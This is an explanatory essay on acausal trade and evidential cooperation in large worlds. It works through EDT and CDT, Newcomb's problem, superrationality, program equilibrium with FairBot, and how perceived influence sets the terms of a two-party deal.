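# Compensation and bargaining terms in acausal trade

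## The decision theory behind trade without contact

Acausal trade is a mutually beneficial exchange between agents who have no causal contact but whose decisions are linked. Neither agent can message the other, check what the other has done or punish a breach. Each does something for the other because doing so is evidence that the other is doing likewise. The idea grew out of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and out of a dispute in that field about whether such evidence is a reason to act at all. The dispute has been running since the late 1960s.

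In *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), Lukas Finnveden begins a theory of acausal deals with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, and each can pay $1 to give the other $3. They choose once, have never met, and will have no contact afterwards. Each cares only about his or her own money.

| | Bob pays | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | Alice +$2, Bob +$2 | Alice −$1, Bob +$3 |
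| Alice refuses | Alice +$3, Bob −$1 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice ends up $1 richer if she refuses than if she pays. Game theorists say that refusing *dominates* paying. The same holds for Bob, so two players who follow this reasoning get nothing when they could have had $2 each.

Arguments from dominance can go wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. So before Alice trusts the table, she has to ask whether Bob's choice depends on hers, and what sort of dependence would count.

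Alice can use conditional probability to express how likely Bob is to pay given her own choice. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that A happens. Suppose Alice has not decided whether to pay, and her uncertainty covers 100 equally likely cases. She pays in 40 of them, and Bob also pays in 30 of those 40. She refuses in the other 60, and Bob pays in 15 of those. Then P(Bob pays | Alice pays) is 30/40, or 75%, and P(Bob pays | Alice refuses) is 15/60, or 25%. She might hold such beliefs because she thinks she and Bob reason alike.

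Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act on whose performance she expects the best outcome. It feeds the conditional probabilities into her calculation:

- Pay: 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25
- Refuse: 0.25 × $3 = $0.75

Paying has the higher expected value by 50 cents. Finnveden reaches the same figure in one step. If Alice's paying makes it 50 percentage points more likely that Bob pays, she expects to gain 50% × $3 − $1 = $0.50. With these stakes, EDT recommends paying only if this increase in probability, which is Alice's *perceived influence* over Bob, exceeds one third. An increase of 20 percentage points would bring her an expected 60 cents for her dollar, so she should refuse.

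Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing she does in her room has any effect in Bob's, so CDT uses the same probability of his paying in both lines. Bob pays in 45 of the 100 cases, which gives:

- Pay: 0.45 × $3 − $1 = $0.35
- Refuse: 0.45 × $3 = $1.35

Refusing is better by exactly $1 whether the figure is 45% or any other number, which is the dominance argument again.

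Causal and evidential theorists agree on the arithmetic. Causal theorists object that EDT confuses producing a good result with producing a sign of one. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does not affect the second. Paying is likewise "auspicious but not efficacious", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Evidential theorists reply that Alice wants money and, given her own beliefs, should expect more of it if she pays.

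### Newcomb's problem and superrationality

The dispute entered philosophy through a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. Robert Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagined a being that has an excellent record of predicting what people will choose. It sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Because the contents are already fixed when the player chooses, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so CDT says to take both. But if the being is right nine times in ten, someone who takes one box can expect $900,000 and someone who takes both can expect $101,000, so EDT says to take one. Causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrational people.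 In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking one box, and a breakdown by field in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* shows 39% for taking both. Among the 48 decision theorists in that breakdown, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured both. Acausal trade therefore starts from a view of choice that most specialists reject, at least in its best-known test case.

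*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (David Lewis, 1979) connects the puzzle to Alice and Bob by arguing that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. One way to predict what Alice will do is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch it. Bob, who faces the same choice, is a replica of a sort, though perhaps a poor one. Lewis also worked out how poor a replica can be before the two theories stop disagreeing. The test uses the average of Alice's confidence that the two choices will match if she pays and her confidence that they will match if she refuses. EDT recommends paying when that average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small sum she gives up to the large sum she hopes for. With Newcomb's thousand and million, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin flip. In the $1-for-$3 game, r is one third and the threshold is two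 thirds, which is equivalent to the one-third gap, and Alice's 75% exceeds it. Lewis himself would still have refused to pay, however alike the two players were and however certain they were of it.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known case for cooperating without contact in a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C to cooperate or D to defect, with that choice counting against each of the other nineteen. If everyone chose C, each would get $57; if everyone chose D, each would get $19. Hofstadter argued that if reason settles the matter at all, it settles it the same way for every rational player, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without communicating. Rational players would then all choose C or all choose D, so they should choose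 C, which gives each of them more. He called reasoners *superrational* if they rely on one another's rationality in this way, rely on the others doing the same, and so on. Fourteen of the twenty defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each.

The argument was about what ideal reasoners would do, so that result doesn't refute it, but it does show how much the argument depends on the reasoners being ideal. One of the friends, Scott Buresh, felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly guessed that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He still defected, because defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators. Buresh used his own leanings as evidence about the others but didn't treat his final choice as evidence in the same way. An evidential theorist has to say that he should have, and would need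 some estimate of how closely the twenty final choices were correlated. Hofstadter's argument covers only the extreme case, in which they are all the same.

### From separate rooms to separate universes

This matters little when people can talk, sign contracts and hold grudges, as they can in most of life, but it starts to matter when the other party is permanently out of reach. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) reserves the phrase "fully acausal" for games between copies that will never interact, such as copies in different universes. Copies in adjoining rooms don't qualify, because they will interact once they have chosen. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) had already described a similar case. If a perfect double in the other half of the universe does whatever Leslie does, then Leslie can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He called this "quasi-causing"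 and distinguished it from true causation.

Caspar Oesterheld developed this idea into a proposal in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). The universe is probably vast, perhaps infinite, and most of it lies beyond any influence from Earth. It probably contains distant agents who reason about odd decisions much as some humans do but who want different things. In Oesterheld's example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can do one more unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value such things as art and science. Far away, an art lover lives in a world already full of interesting things but also full of suffering, which she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help the other is evidence that the other will do the same,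 and both do better by their own standards when they cooperate. Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a form of acausal trade that relies on similarity between distant decision-makers rather than on their simulating each other.

The example also shows how agents this far apart can compensate each other without sending money or goods. Alice compensates Bob by doing something in her own location that he wants done.

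A follower of CDT can sometimes achieve cooperation by making a binding commitment beforehand. Oesterheld imagines a player who learns that a perfect predictor will copy her tonight and make her play against the copies tomorrow. CDT advises her to bind herself to cooperate before the copying, since that commitment will cause every copy to cooperate too. But agents in remote galaxies are not copies of her future self, and no commitment she makes now has any causal effect on them. Oesterheld concludes that such commitments do not yield cooperation with other parts of the universe, except in a weaker form on one interpretation of quantum mechanics. EDT does support this cooperation, and several newer rivals of CDT also count the link between similar decisions as a reason to act. Oesterheld's argument is meant to work under most of those rivals.

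### Resemblance and prediction

Alice can have two kinds of reasons to think that Bob will pay if she does. He may resemble her, so the considerations that lead her to pay will probably lead him to pay too. Or he may be able to predict her, and have a policy of paying only those he predicts will pay him. ECL relies on resemblance. *Acausal Trade*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, emphasizes prediction: each party knows or guesses how the other's mind works, perhaps by simulating it, and cooperates because the other would foresee a defection. On this account, the traders need not be alike or want the same things. Each may not know whether the other exists, and may have to act on a probability that it does.

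The wiki uses this to answer the worry that Alice could cheat by letting Bob commit himself and then backing out at the last moment. Backing out is also a choice, and a good enough predictor would have foreseen it. If the link is resemblance instead, Alice should expect that if her reasoning ends in a last-minute betrayal, Bob's does too. Neither answer would persuade Lewis, who would say that Bob has by now either done his part or not, whatever Alice does.

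Alice's knowledge can break the link altogether. Oesterheld describes a player in a game like Hofstadter's who takes her postcard, marked C, to the post office. The clerk, who has become almost perfect at forecasting the replies, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so she loses the evidential reason to cooperate. She loses it because she knows the answers, not because they are fixed. Hofstadter held that a player should cooperate even with everyone else's answers on the table in front of him, as long as the envelopes were sealed.

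Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees "no principled distinction" between trade by mutual simulation, which relies on prediction, and ECL, which relies on resemblance. Treutlein's reason is that the distant agent is similar but not identical to oneself, and faces a similar but not identical decision. To learn what her own choice indicates about Bob's, Alice has to work out what a process somewhat like hers would do in a situation somewhat like hers, while Bob's process is trying to work out the same thing about her. She can't settle her conditional probabilities first and then pick the act that scores best, because what Bob does may depend on how she is disposed to respond to him. Like two agents simulating each other, she is already making choices while she forms the beliefs that were supposed to guide them.

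This seems right for the cases that matter to trade. The problem vanishes between exact copies, since each does whatever the other does, but they usually have little to trade. Lewis's treatment of a fellow prisoner as a rough replica also supports this view, because it makes resemblance another means of prediction. There is still a practical difference, since Treutlein thinks that humans might manage ECL, while trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

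### What a deal needs, and what it leaves open

By either route, a deal is possible only if each side cares about what happens where the other acts. Someone who values only events in her own neighbourhood gains nothing from a stranger's generosity in another galaxy. The LessWrong entry responds to the objection that nobody could care about beings they will never meet, and who may not exist, by comparing such concern to the grief people already feel over suffering in distant countries or past centuries. This shows that such concern is possible, but not how strong or common it is among the agents in question.

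Each side must also be able to do something the other wants without giving up so much that they can't both gain. If one party is too weak to offer much of value, the stronger one has no reason to take part. Only the link between their choices enforces the deal, because reputation, retaliation and courts all depend on a causal connection that the parties lack.

In the $1-for-$3 game, Alice and Bob have the same two options, so Bob can only do his part by paying his dollar. The terms are less obvious in Finnveden's next example, where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. He might send $1 to match what she spent, $5 to match what he received, or something in between. Some amounts would leave one of them worse off than if they hadn't taken part.

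Ordinary traders settle terms by haggling. Bob offers $1, Alice turns it down, and they go on until they agree or one of them walks away. In acausal trade, Alice and Bob can't exchange offers, so each has to work out the terms alone. If they settle on different deals, Alice may pay her dollar expecting a sum that Bob never thought of sending. Treutlein therefore models ECL as a bargaining problem over how much each side should give, even though no bargaining takes place.

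## What it means to influence a choice you cannot cause

To work out which terms would suit her, Alice needs a figure for how much her own choice tells her about Bob's. This figure is her perceived influence over him, or c_AB for short. It is the difference between two conditional probabilities:

c_AB = P(Bob does his part | Alice does hers) − P(Bob does his part | Alice does not do hers)

Both probabilities are Alice's estimates. Bob has his own estimate of his influence over her, c_BA, which may differ from her estimate of her influence over him. Finnveden uses the same subtraction in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, because an agent who hopes to affect another cares about changing the probability of the other's action.

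A high chance that Bob will pay gives Alice no reason to pay if he is just as likely to pay when she doesn't. Suppose that in the $1-for-$3 game Alice might face either of two Bobs.

| | Bob pays if Alice pays | Bob pays if Alice refuses | c_AB | Alice expects if she pays | Alice expects if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous Bob | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | $1.85 | $2.70 |
| Grudging Bob | 40% | 2% | 0.38 | $0.20 | $0.06 |

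Alice would much rather face the generous Bob, but under EDT she should not pay him. He is only 5 percentage points more likely to pay if she pays than if she doesn't. That increase is worth 15 cents to her, and paying costs her a dollar. With the grudging Bob, the increase is 38 points, which is worth $1.14, so she should pay.

The word "perceived" also matters, because Alice has influence over Bob only while she is unsure what they will both do. Oesterheld notes that correlation between decisions makes sense here only if probabilities are degrees of belief. If two similar agents kept making the same decision, a statistician would find no correlation in the record, because neither decision ever varied.

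In principle, Alice could estimate it from data. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes observing similar agents facing the same decision, recording what they knew, what they chose and how they fared, and calculating the conditional probabilities from those records. Nobody has such records for strangers in other galaxies, so she has to reason from what she believes about minds like hers and Bob's.

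Her influence could also be negative, in which case helping would make others less likely to help. Oesterheld doubts that this is common. Someone who thinks that 0.1% of agents cooperate, and then learns that one randomly chosen agent does, should raise the estimate a little. A group can also contain only so much negative correlation. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. For n agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero in a large group.

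### Similarity and the analogous action

Similarity gives Alice influence only if it extends to the reasons for her choice. Under Oesterheld's rule, an agent who acts solely for some reason X learns nothing from doing so about people who don't know or care about X. If Alice cooperates because she accepts the argument for superrationality, she learns nothing about 19 players who all make fun of it. The same rule explains why making an exception for oneself doesn't work. A player named Dennis might decide that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But he exempts himself because he wants to do well, and a player named Dana has the same reason to exempt Dana. His policy is therefore evidence that the others are making exceptions for themselves.

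So Alice has to ask what Bob would do if he acted for reasons like hers, which is his *analogous action*. This is easy to identify in a symmetric game, where if Alice pays, the analogous action is for Bob to pay too. It is much harder when the parties have different options, as in Oesterheld's example of three players who own cake and can send pieces to one another without communicating. The units of enjoyment below can be compared within a row but not between players.

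| | Owns | Enjoyment from each strawberry cake | Enjoyment from each vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

All three can do better by trading. If player 1 ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla, their enjoyment rises from 3, 3 and 1 to 5, 4 and 2. Infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. But it is unclear how much vanilla player 1 should expect in return if she sends her strawberry cake to player 2. Even if the three reason identically, that doesn't determine which piece of one player's cake corresponds to which piece of another's.

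Oesterheld's solution is to look for the correlation in how the players judge outcomes. Player 1 can't send what player 2 sends, but both can adopt the same *compromise utility function*, which scores outcomes by everyone's preferences. Each player then finds the plan with the highest score and carries out her own part. Oesterheld shows, using a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the score must be a weighted sum of the players' utilities if it meets one modest condition: whenever everyone likes one prospect at least as much as another, the score doesn't rank the first one lower. If each player's actions also contribute separately to everyone's utility, as seems likely when the players live in different parts of the universe, each can maximize the score locally without working out what the others are doing.

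The weights still matter a lot. If the players just added up the numbers in the table, all the strawberry would go to player 2 and all the vanilla to player 1, leaving player 3 with nothing. Oesterheld also concedes that if one player adopts a standard, the others won't necessarily adopt it, and considers it especially unlikely that distant agents will arrive at exactly the same plan, since they know different things about the universe and about one another's values.

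### Finnveden's joint-policy procedure

Finnveden extends the same approach by treating "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action. Some resolutions are general enough that the analogy between two agents' choices is fairly clear. If Alice resolves to be more inclined to help other value systems, Bob can make the same resolution, whatever his circumstances. But this leaves open how much help each should give, and they may not be equally well placed to give it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is the older name for ECL) points out that agents with some value systems may have more reason to think about cooperation, know more about the other agents, or be better known to them.

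Finnveden therefore proposes a more abstract procedure, which agents in very different situations could all try to approximate:

1. Alice considers all the other agents who are trying to decide what to do.
2. She searches for a *joint policy*, meaning a list of what each of them, including herself, should do.
3. She checks that she expects to do better by following the procedure than by pursuing her own values alone. Any gain has to come from the others' being more likely to do their parts if she does hers, so she needs an estimate of her influence over them.
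4. She checks that every other agent would expect to do better too. For this she needs to estimate how much influence *they* think they have over her and over one another.
5. Among the policies that pass, she prefers one that the others are likely to find as well. It should be Pareto optimal by the participants' own beliefs, divide the gains fairly, and either stand out as a natural choice or still work if others arrive at a slightly different policy.
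6. She does what the policy assigns to her.

The procedure is separate from the policy, and only the procedure has to be common to everyone. In the game where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5 and Bob can transfer any amount, Alice asks how much more likely Bob is to follow the procedure if she follows it. The joint policy then specifies how much Bob transfers, so she no longer has to ask what amount her paying $1 is evidence for.

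Finnveden argues that this influence should be large because the case for the procedure is the same for everybody. The procedure asks an agent to depart from pursuing her own values only when she expects to gain by it. This argument applies equally to Alice and Bob, so Alice's reason for accepting the procedure is also a reason for Bob to accept it.

The answer is plausible as long as both agents are aware of the argument and can carry out the steps, but Finnveden acknowledges that this may not hold. Step 4 would be manageable if everyone's beliefs were common knowledge, but real agents would be making wild guesses about each other's beliefs, and about each other's guesses. It is also unclear whether a rough human attempt at the procedure is evidence that much more sophisticated agents are carrying out a much better version. Besides following this procedure or acting purely in her own interest,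 Alice could look for another scheme of cooperation that suits her better, including one that excludes a third party.

Critics of ECL have raised a more basic doubt about how similarly agents with different values make decisions. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model on which agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If so, Alice has the most influence over people she has no need to trade with. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts that in theory anyone should cooperate as ECL recommends, but argues that this changes nothing in practice unless an agent has counterparts with different values and can find out what those values are, how common they are and what to do about them. An abstract procedure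 like Finnveden's partly answers the doubt, because it doesn't refer to any particular values. Some doubt remains because an agent's values may affect whether she finds the procedure attractive.

### Prediction

Bob doesn't have to resemble Alice if he can predict her. Suppose he predicts her choice correctly with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes, and pays only if he predicts that she will pay. If she pays, he pays whenever he is right, which has probability *p*. If she refuses, he pays only when he is wrong, which has probability 1 − *p*. So

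c_AB = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

A predictor who is right half the time gives her no influence, one who is right 90% of the time gives her 0.8, and a perfect one gives her 1. In the $1-for-$3 game she needs an influence of more than one third, so Bob has to be right more than two thirds of the time. The formula also gives the $799,000 advantage of taking one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is 90% accurate (0.8 × $1,000,000 − $1,000).

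Bob's predictions have to be accurate both for people who pay and for people who refuse. If 95% of people in Alice's position pay, a forecaster who always predicts payment is right 95% of the time, but Alice has no influence over him because he predicts the same thing for those who refuse. More generally, Alice's influence over Bob is the percentage of payers he predicts will pay minus the percentage of refusers he predicts will pay.

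So far we have taken Bob's policy as given. But once he has predicted that Alice will pay, he gains by paying only if her payment depends on his. Suppose, then, that she is also a predictor and pays only if she expects him to. To predict what he will do, she has to follow his reasoning, which includes his attempt to follow hers, and so on without end. Even if they could finish, their policies wouldn't determine the outcome, because both paying and both refusing are consistent with them.

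Other pairs of policies have no consistent outcome. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two players who always make the same decision, each planning to cooperate if the other will defect and to defect if the other will cooperate. Whether both cooperate or both defect, each breaks her own rule. The post attributes this problem to game theory's usual assumption that rational players are logically omniscient, meaning that they already know everything that follows from what they know. Under that assumption, a player who knows what the other will decide, and that their decisions will match, already knows her own decision and has nothing left to decide.

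### Programs that read each other's code

Mutual prediction between computer programs is exact enough to study, and the regress is avoidable there. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a setting that game theorists have studied since the 1980s. Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code first. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different program.

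One example, which Tennenholtz and others proposed independently, is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and a player who submits any other program gets a payoff of at most 1 instead of 2. The arrangement is fragile because adding even a comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

Critch's alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, although one would expect both to defect because each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first, as did Critch.

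They cooperate if *k* is large enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If there is a proof of S within the length limit, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true.
2. That much is clear from the code, so the proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S".
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can also prove S.
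4. So there is a proof of S. Each program finds it, and both cooperate.

Löb's original theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch proved a bounded version. Roughly, if the system can prove for every *k* that a sufficiently short proof of a statement about *k* would make that statement true, then it can prove the statement for every *k* above some threshold. The length that counts as "sufficiently short" must grow fast enough with *k*. Critch then used this to show that the two programs need not be copies. Any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate with each other, given enough room to search, even if they were written in different languages by people who have never met. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

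A simpler design needs no proofs. With some small probability, say 1%, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each layer of simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 100 layers on average. The program in the last layer cooperates, and each layer above copies that move, so both players cooperate. A player who instead submits a program that always defects gets 3 in 1% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.02, which is less than the 2 from cooperating.

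Two things limit how much this helps explain acausal trade. First, reading the opponent's code is a causal connection. A player who submits FairBot causes the opposing program to cooperate, so even a follower of CDT could approve of submitting it. Alice and Bob have no code to read and would have to model each other from a distance. Second, program equilibrium doesn't determine which deal the players reach. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and every possible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the other could hold her down to is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

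### Whether influence is a reason to act

None of this will move a causal theorist, who can accept every figure for c_AB and deny that it has anything to do with what Alice should choose. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a form that shows exactly where they part. Let K stand for a way things might be that Alice's act does not affect. In slightly condensed form, the value of an act A is:

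- EDT: the sum over K of P(K | A) × (expected utility given K and A)
- CDT: the sum over K of P(K) × (expected utility given K and A)

Bob's choice is part of K. The quantity c_AB measures how much the probability of that choice varies with Alice's act, so it affects the result of the EDT formula but not the CDT one. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a causal agent who follows the CDT reasoning when facing a perfect psychological twin, thinking, "My action will not affect that of my twin."

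David Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, like an ostrich that feels safer with its head in the sand. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for it, since other theories recommend taking one box for different reasons. They offer a new case in which kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

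John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged after seeing red, or he may have seen green first. If he saw green first, the two lights cancel out and his chance of torture is only 50%. His overall confidence is therefore between 50% and 90% if he pays, so he should pay according to EDT. But the coin has already landed, so paying only makes the light less informative.

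Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument depends on a disputed view about how people should update their beliefs when they don't know what time it is. If they are right, though, evidence of a good outcome is not always a reason to act, and a defender of acausal trade needs to explain why evidence of Bob's choice is different. Under *functional decision theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares's rival to both CDT and EDT, an agent considers what would follow if her decision procedure produced one output or another, wherever that procedure is running. The theory endorses cooperating with her twin, who runs the same procedure and so would cooperate if she did. It does not endorse John's dollar, because his procedure has no bearing on the coin. It is harder to say how much of Alice's influence over a merely similar Bob the theory would count, because he may not be running her procedure at all.

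### When self-knowledge removes the correlation

Another objection is that, even if EDT is correct, Alice has no influence once she knows herself well enough. Suppose she thinks that she and Bob have the same temperament, which is equally likely to be trusting or wary. Trusting people pay 90% of the time and wary people 10%, and nothing else links the two choices. Before she examines her feelings, her paying would be good evidence that both of them are trusting. P(Bob pays | Alice pays) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and P(Bob pays | Alice refuses) is 18%, so her influence is 0.64. If she then examines her feelings and concludes that she is trusting, Bob pays with probability 90% whatever she does. Her influence is now zero, so under EDT she should refuse.

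Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence of EDT, and it was originally meant to save the theory from cases where it seems to give bad advice. In one case Oesterheld discusses, a gene makes people both chew gum and develop throat abscesses, while gum itself protects against abscesses. EDT seems to advise against chewing, since chewing is a sign of the gene. But if the gene works by giving people an urge to chew, anyone who notices the urge already has that evidence, so she may as well chew. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells developed this line of thought, and Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses models of deliberation to argue that it can also succeed in Newcomb's problem, where EDT would then agree with CDT. That would weaken the case for acausal trade. However, the result depends on exactly what the agent learns about herself, and in problems where her deliberation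 is unstable it may not yield a settled answer.

Oesterheld replies that the correlation behind trade is different. A gene influences the decision from outside, through an urge that comes first, whereas similar reasoners are correlated in the conclusions they reach. Alice can know her temperament, her values and her fondness for Bob and still not know what she will conclude, because she hasn't finished thinking. If Bob is working through the same argument, her conclusion gives her information about his that she could not have gained earlier by introspection. In the example with the two temperaments, introspection removed her influence only because, by stipulation, nothing else linked the choices.

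If Alice is certain that she will pay once she has finished deliberating, then refusing has probability zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats this as a serious defect in EDT, since an agent who can foresee her own act can no longer compare it with the alternatives. Because c_AB has no value once Alice is sure, she has to calculate it while she is still uncertain what she will do.

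A bolder reply is that she should do whatever she would have committed to before learning the awkward fact. This is called *updateless* reasoning, and Oesterheld favours it. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks her for $100, and on heads it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once she has seen tails, paying looks like a pure loss, but an updateless agent pays. For the same reason, she would keep cooperating in Hofstadter's game after a postal clerk told her that nearly everyone else would defect.

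Updatelessness is a further commitment that an ordinary evidential agent might not choose. In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each pick a successor to play a game in which a player can pay $1 to give the other $10. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob sends an updateless successor, which would almost certainly act the same way as an updateless successor of hers. Using Alice's prior beliefs, her updateless successor would expect to gain about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 from cooperating, so it would cooperate. But if her choice of successor gives no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do, sending one that always defects saves her $1 without reducing what she expects to receive, so EDT recommends the defector. Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent wants her successors to help those with whom *she* was correlated when she chose them, and doesn't want them to act on new correlations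 of their own.

### Whether a correlation can be wrong

All these replies assume that Alice has a reasonable estimate of c_AB. Martín Soto, who writes on coordination between agents who can only reason about one another, argues that c_AB may have no correct value.

Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that know each other's code but can't work out in advance what it will output. Alice notices that the two programs have a similar structure and concludes that they will probably give the same output. She is now relying on claims of the form "if my code outputs *cooperate*, so will his". But whether her code outputs *cooperate* is a mathematical fact, so one of the two cases she is comparing is impossible, just as it is impossible for a given digit of π to be different. A mathematician can't calculate what else would be true if that digit were different, because the supposition contradicts the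 mathematics she would use.

Soto grants that Alice can learn which patterns tend to hold between programs, as mathematicians develop a sense of which conjectures are promising. Her habits of thought improve when she gets a real mathematical question wrong and finds out, but she gets no such correction about cases that didn't happen. Her perceived influence, c_AB, is the difference between two probabilities, and she can only ever find herself in one of the two cases. Suppose two versions of Alice both give Bob a 25% chance of paying if she refuses, but one gives him a 75% chance of paying if she pays and the other gives him 30%. Their estimates of her influence are 0.50 and 0.05, so in the $1-for-$3 game the first should pay and the second should refuse. The one who refuses never sees what would have followed from paying, so even if she refuses forever, experience can't show her whether refusing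 is a mistake.

In Soto's example, Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will lead Bob to cooperate. Her habits of thought lead her to expect that he would react badly, so she drops the idea. Bob, meanwhile, has concluded that he would have reciprocated. They lose the gains from cooperating, and neither has made a prediction that turned out false. Soto adds that even *logical inductors*, idealized reasoners whose beliefs about mathematics become arbitrarily good over time, can stay stuck in a failure to cooperate if they start with the wrong assumptions.

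Soto finds difficulties with several possible remedies. Alice could try to reason with Bob's habits of thought instead of her own, but predicting how he would react is the same kind of problem. If they had a channel, they could talk, but they might disagree about what "if you say *coconut*, I will cooperate" implies about the speaker's behaviour. They could turn themselves into something like FairBot, but each would first have to judge whether doing so was likely to go well. They could also occasionally act at random, which would let them discover that cooperation works. But random acts can also disrupt cooperation that was going well, and agents who will never see each other's response, as is true of most acausal traders, learn nothing from them.

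The most hopeful answer is that capable reasoners will converge anyway. If a small set of methods is the most efficient way to predict real mathematics, every sufficiently capable agent may end up using those methods, and they would then also agree about cases that never happen. Beliefs such as "my near-copy will do what I do" seem especially likely to be shared. Soto leans towards this view and puts the chance that superintelligent agents would fail to coordinate because of such disagreements at 20%, assuming that they are only trying to coordinate. Oesterheld is more confident that there is something to converge on. On Oesterheld's view, correlations between decisions follow from the right theories of inductive reasoning and decision. Those theories probably depend on an agent's starting assumptions, but it still makes sense to think of them as having a correct solution.

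Soto's conclusion is compatible with EDT. Under EDT, Alice's choice depends on what she believes, so she can have a reason to pay even if no fact outside her makes her estimate of c_AB correct. The conclusion causes more trouble for the step in Finnveden's procedure where she estimates how much influence Bob thinks he has over her. If there were a correct figure, she could work it out and trust Bob to do the same. Without one, she has to guess how he happens to think.

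## When compensation makes a two-party deal acceptable

Once Alice has an estimate of her influence over Bob, she can check whether a proposed deal is worth joining. Let g_A be what she gains if Bob does his part, and l_A what she loses by doing hers. If she takes part, she expects P(Bob does his part | Alice does hers) × g_A − l_A. If she stays out, she expects P(Bob does his part | Alice does not do hers) × g_A. The first exceeds the second by c_AB × g_A − l_A, so she should take part if that difference is positive. Bob makes the same calculation with his own figures, which gives two tests:

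- Alice accepts if c_AB × g_A > l_A
- Bob accepts if c_BA × g_B > l_B

Alice multiplies her gain by her influence on Bob, but she counts her loss in full because she bears it whatever Bob does. In the $1-for-$3 game with an influence of 0.5 each way, both players pass, because the discounted gain of $1.50 exceeds the $1 loss.

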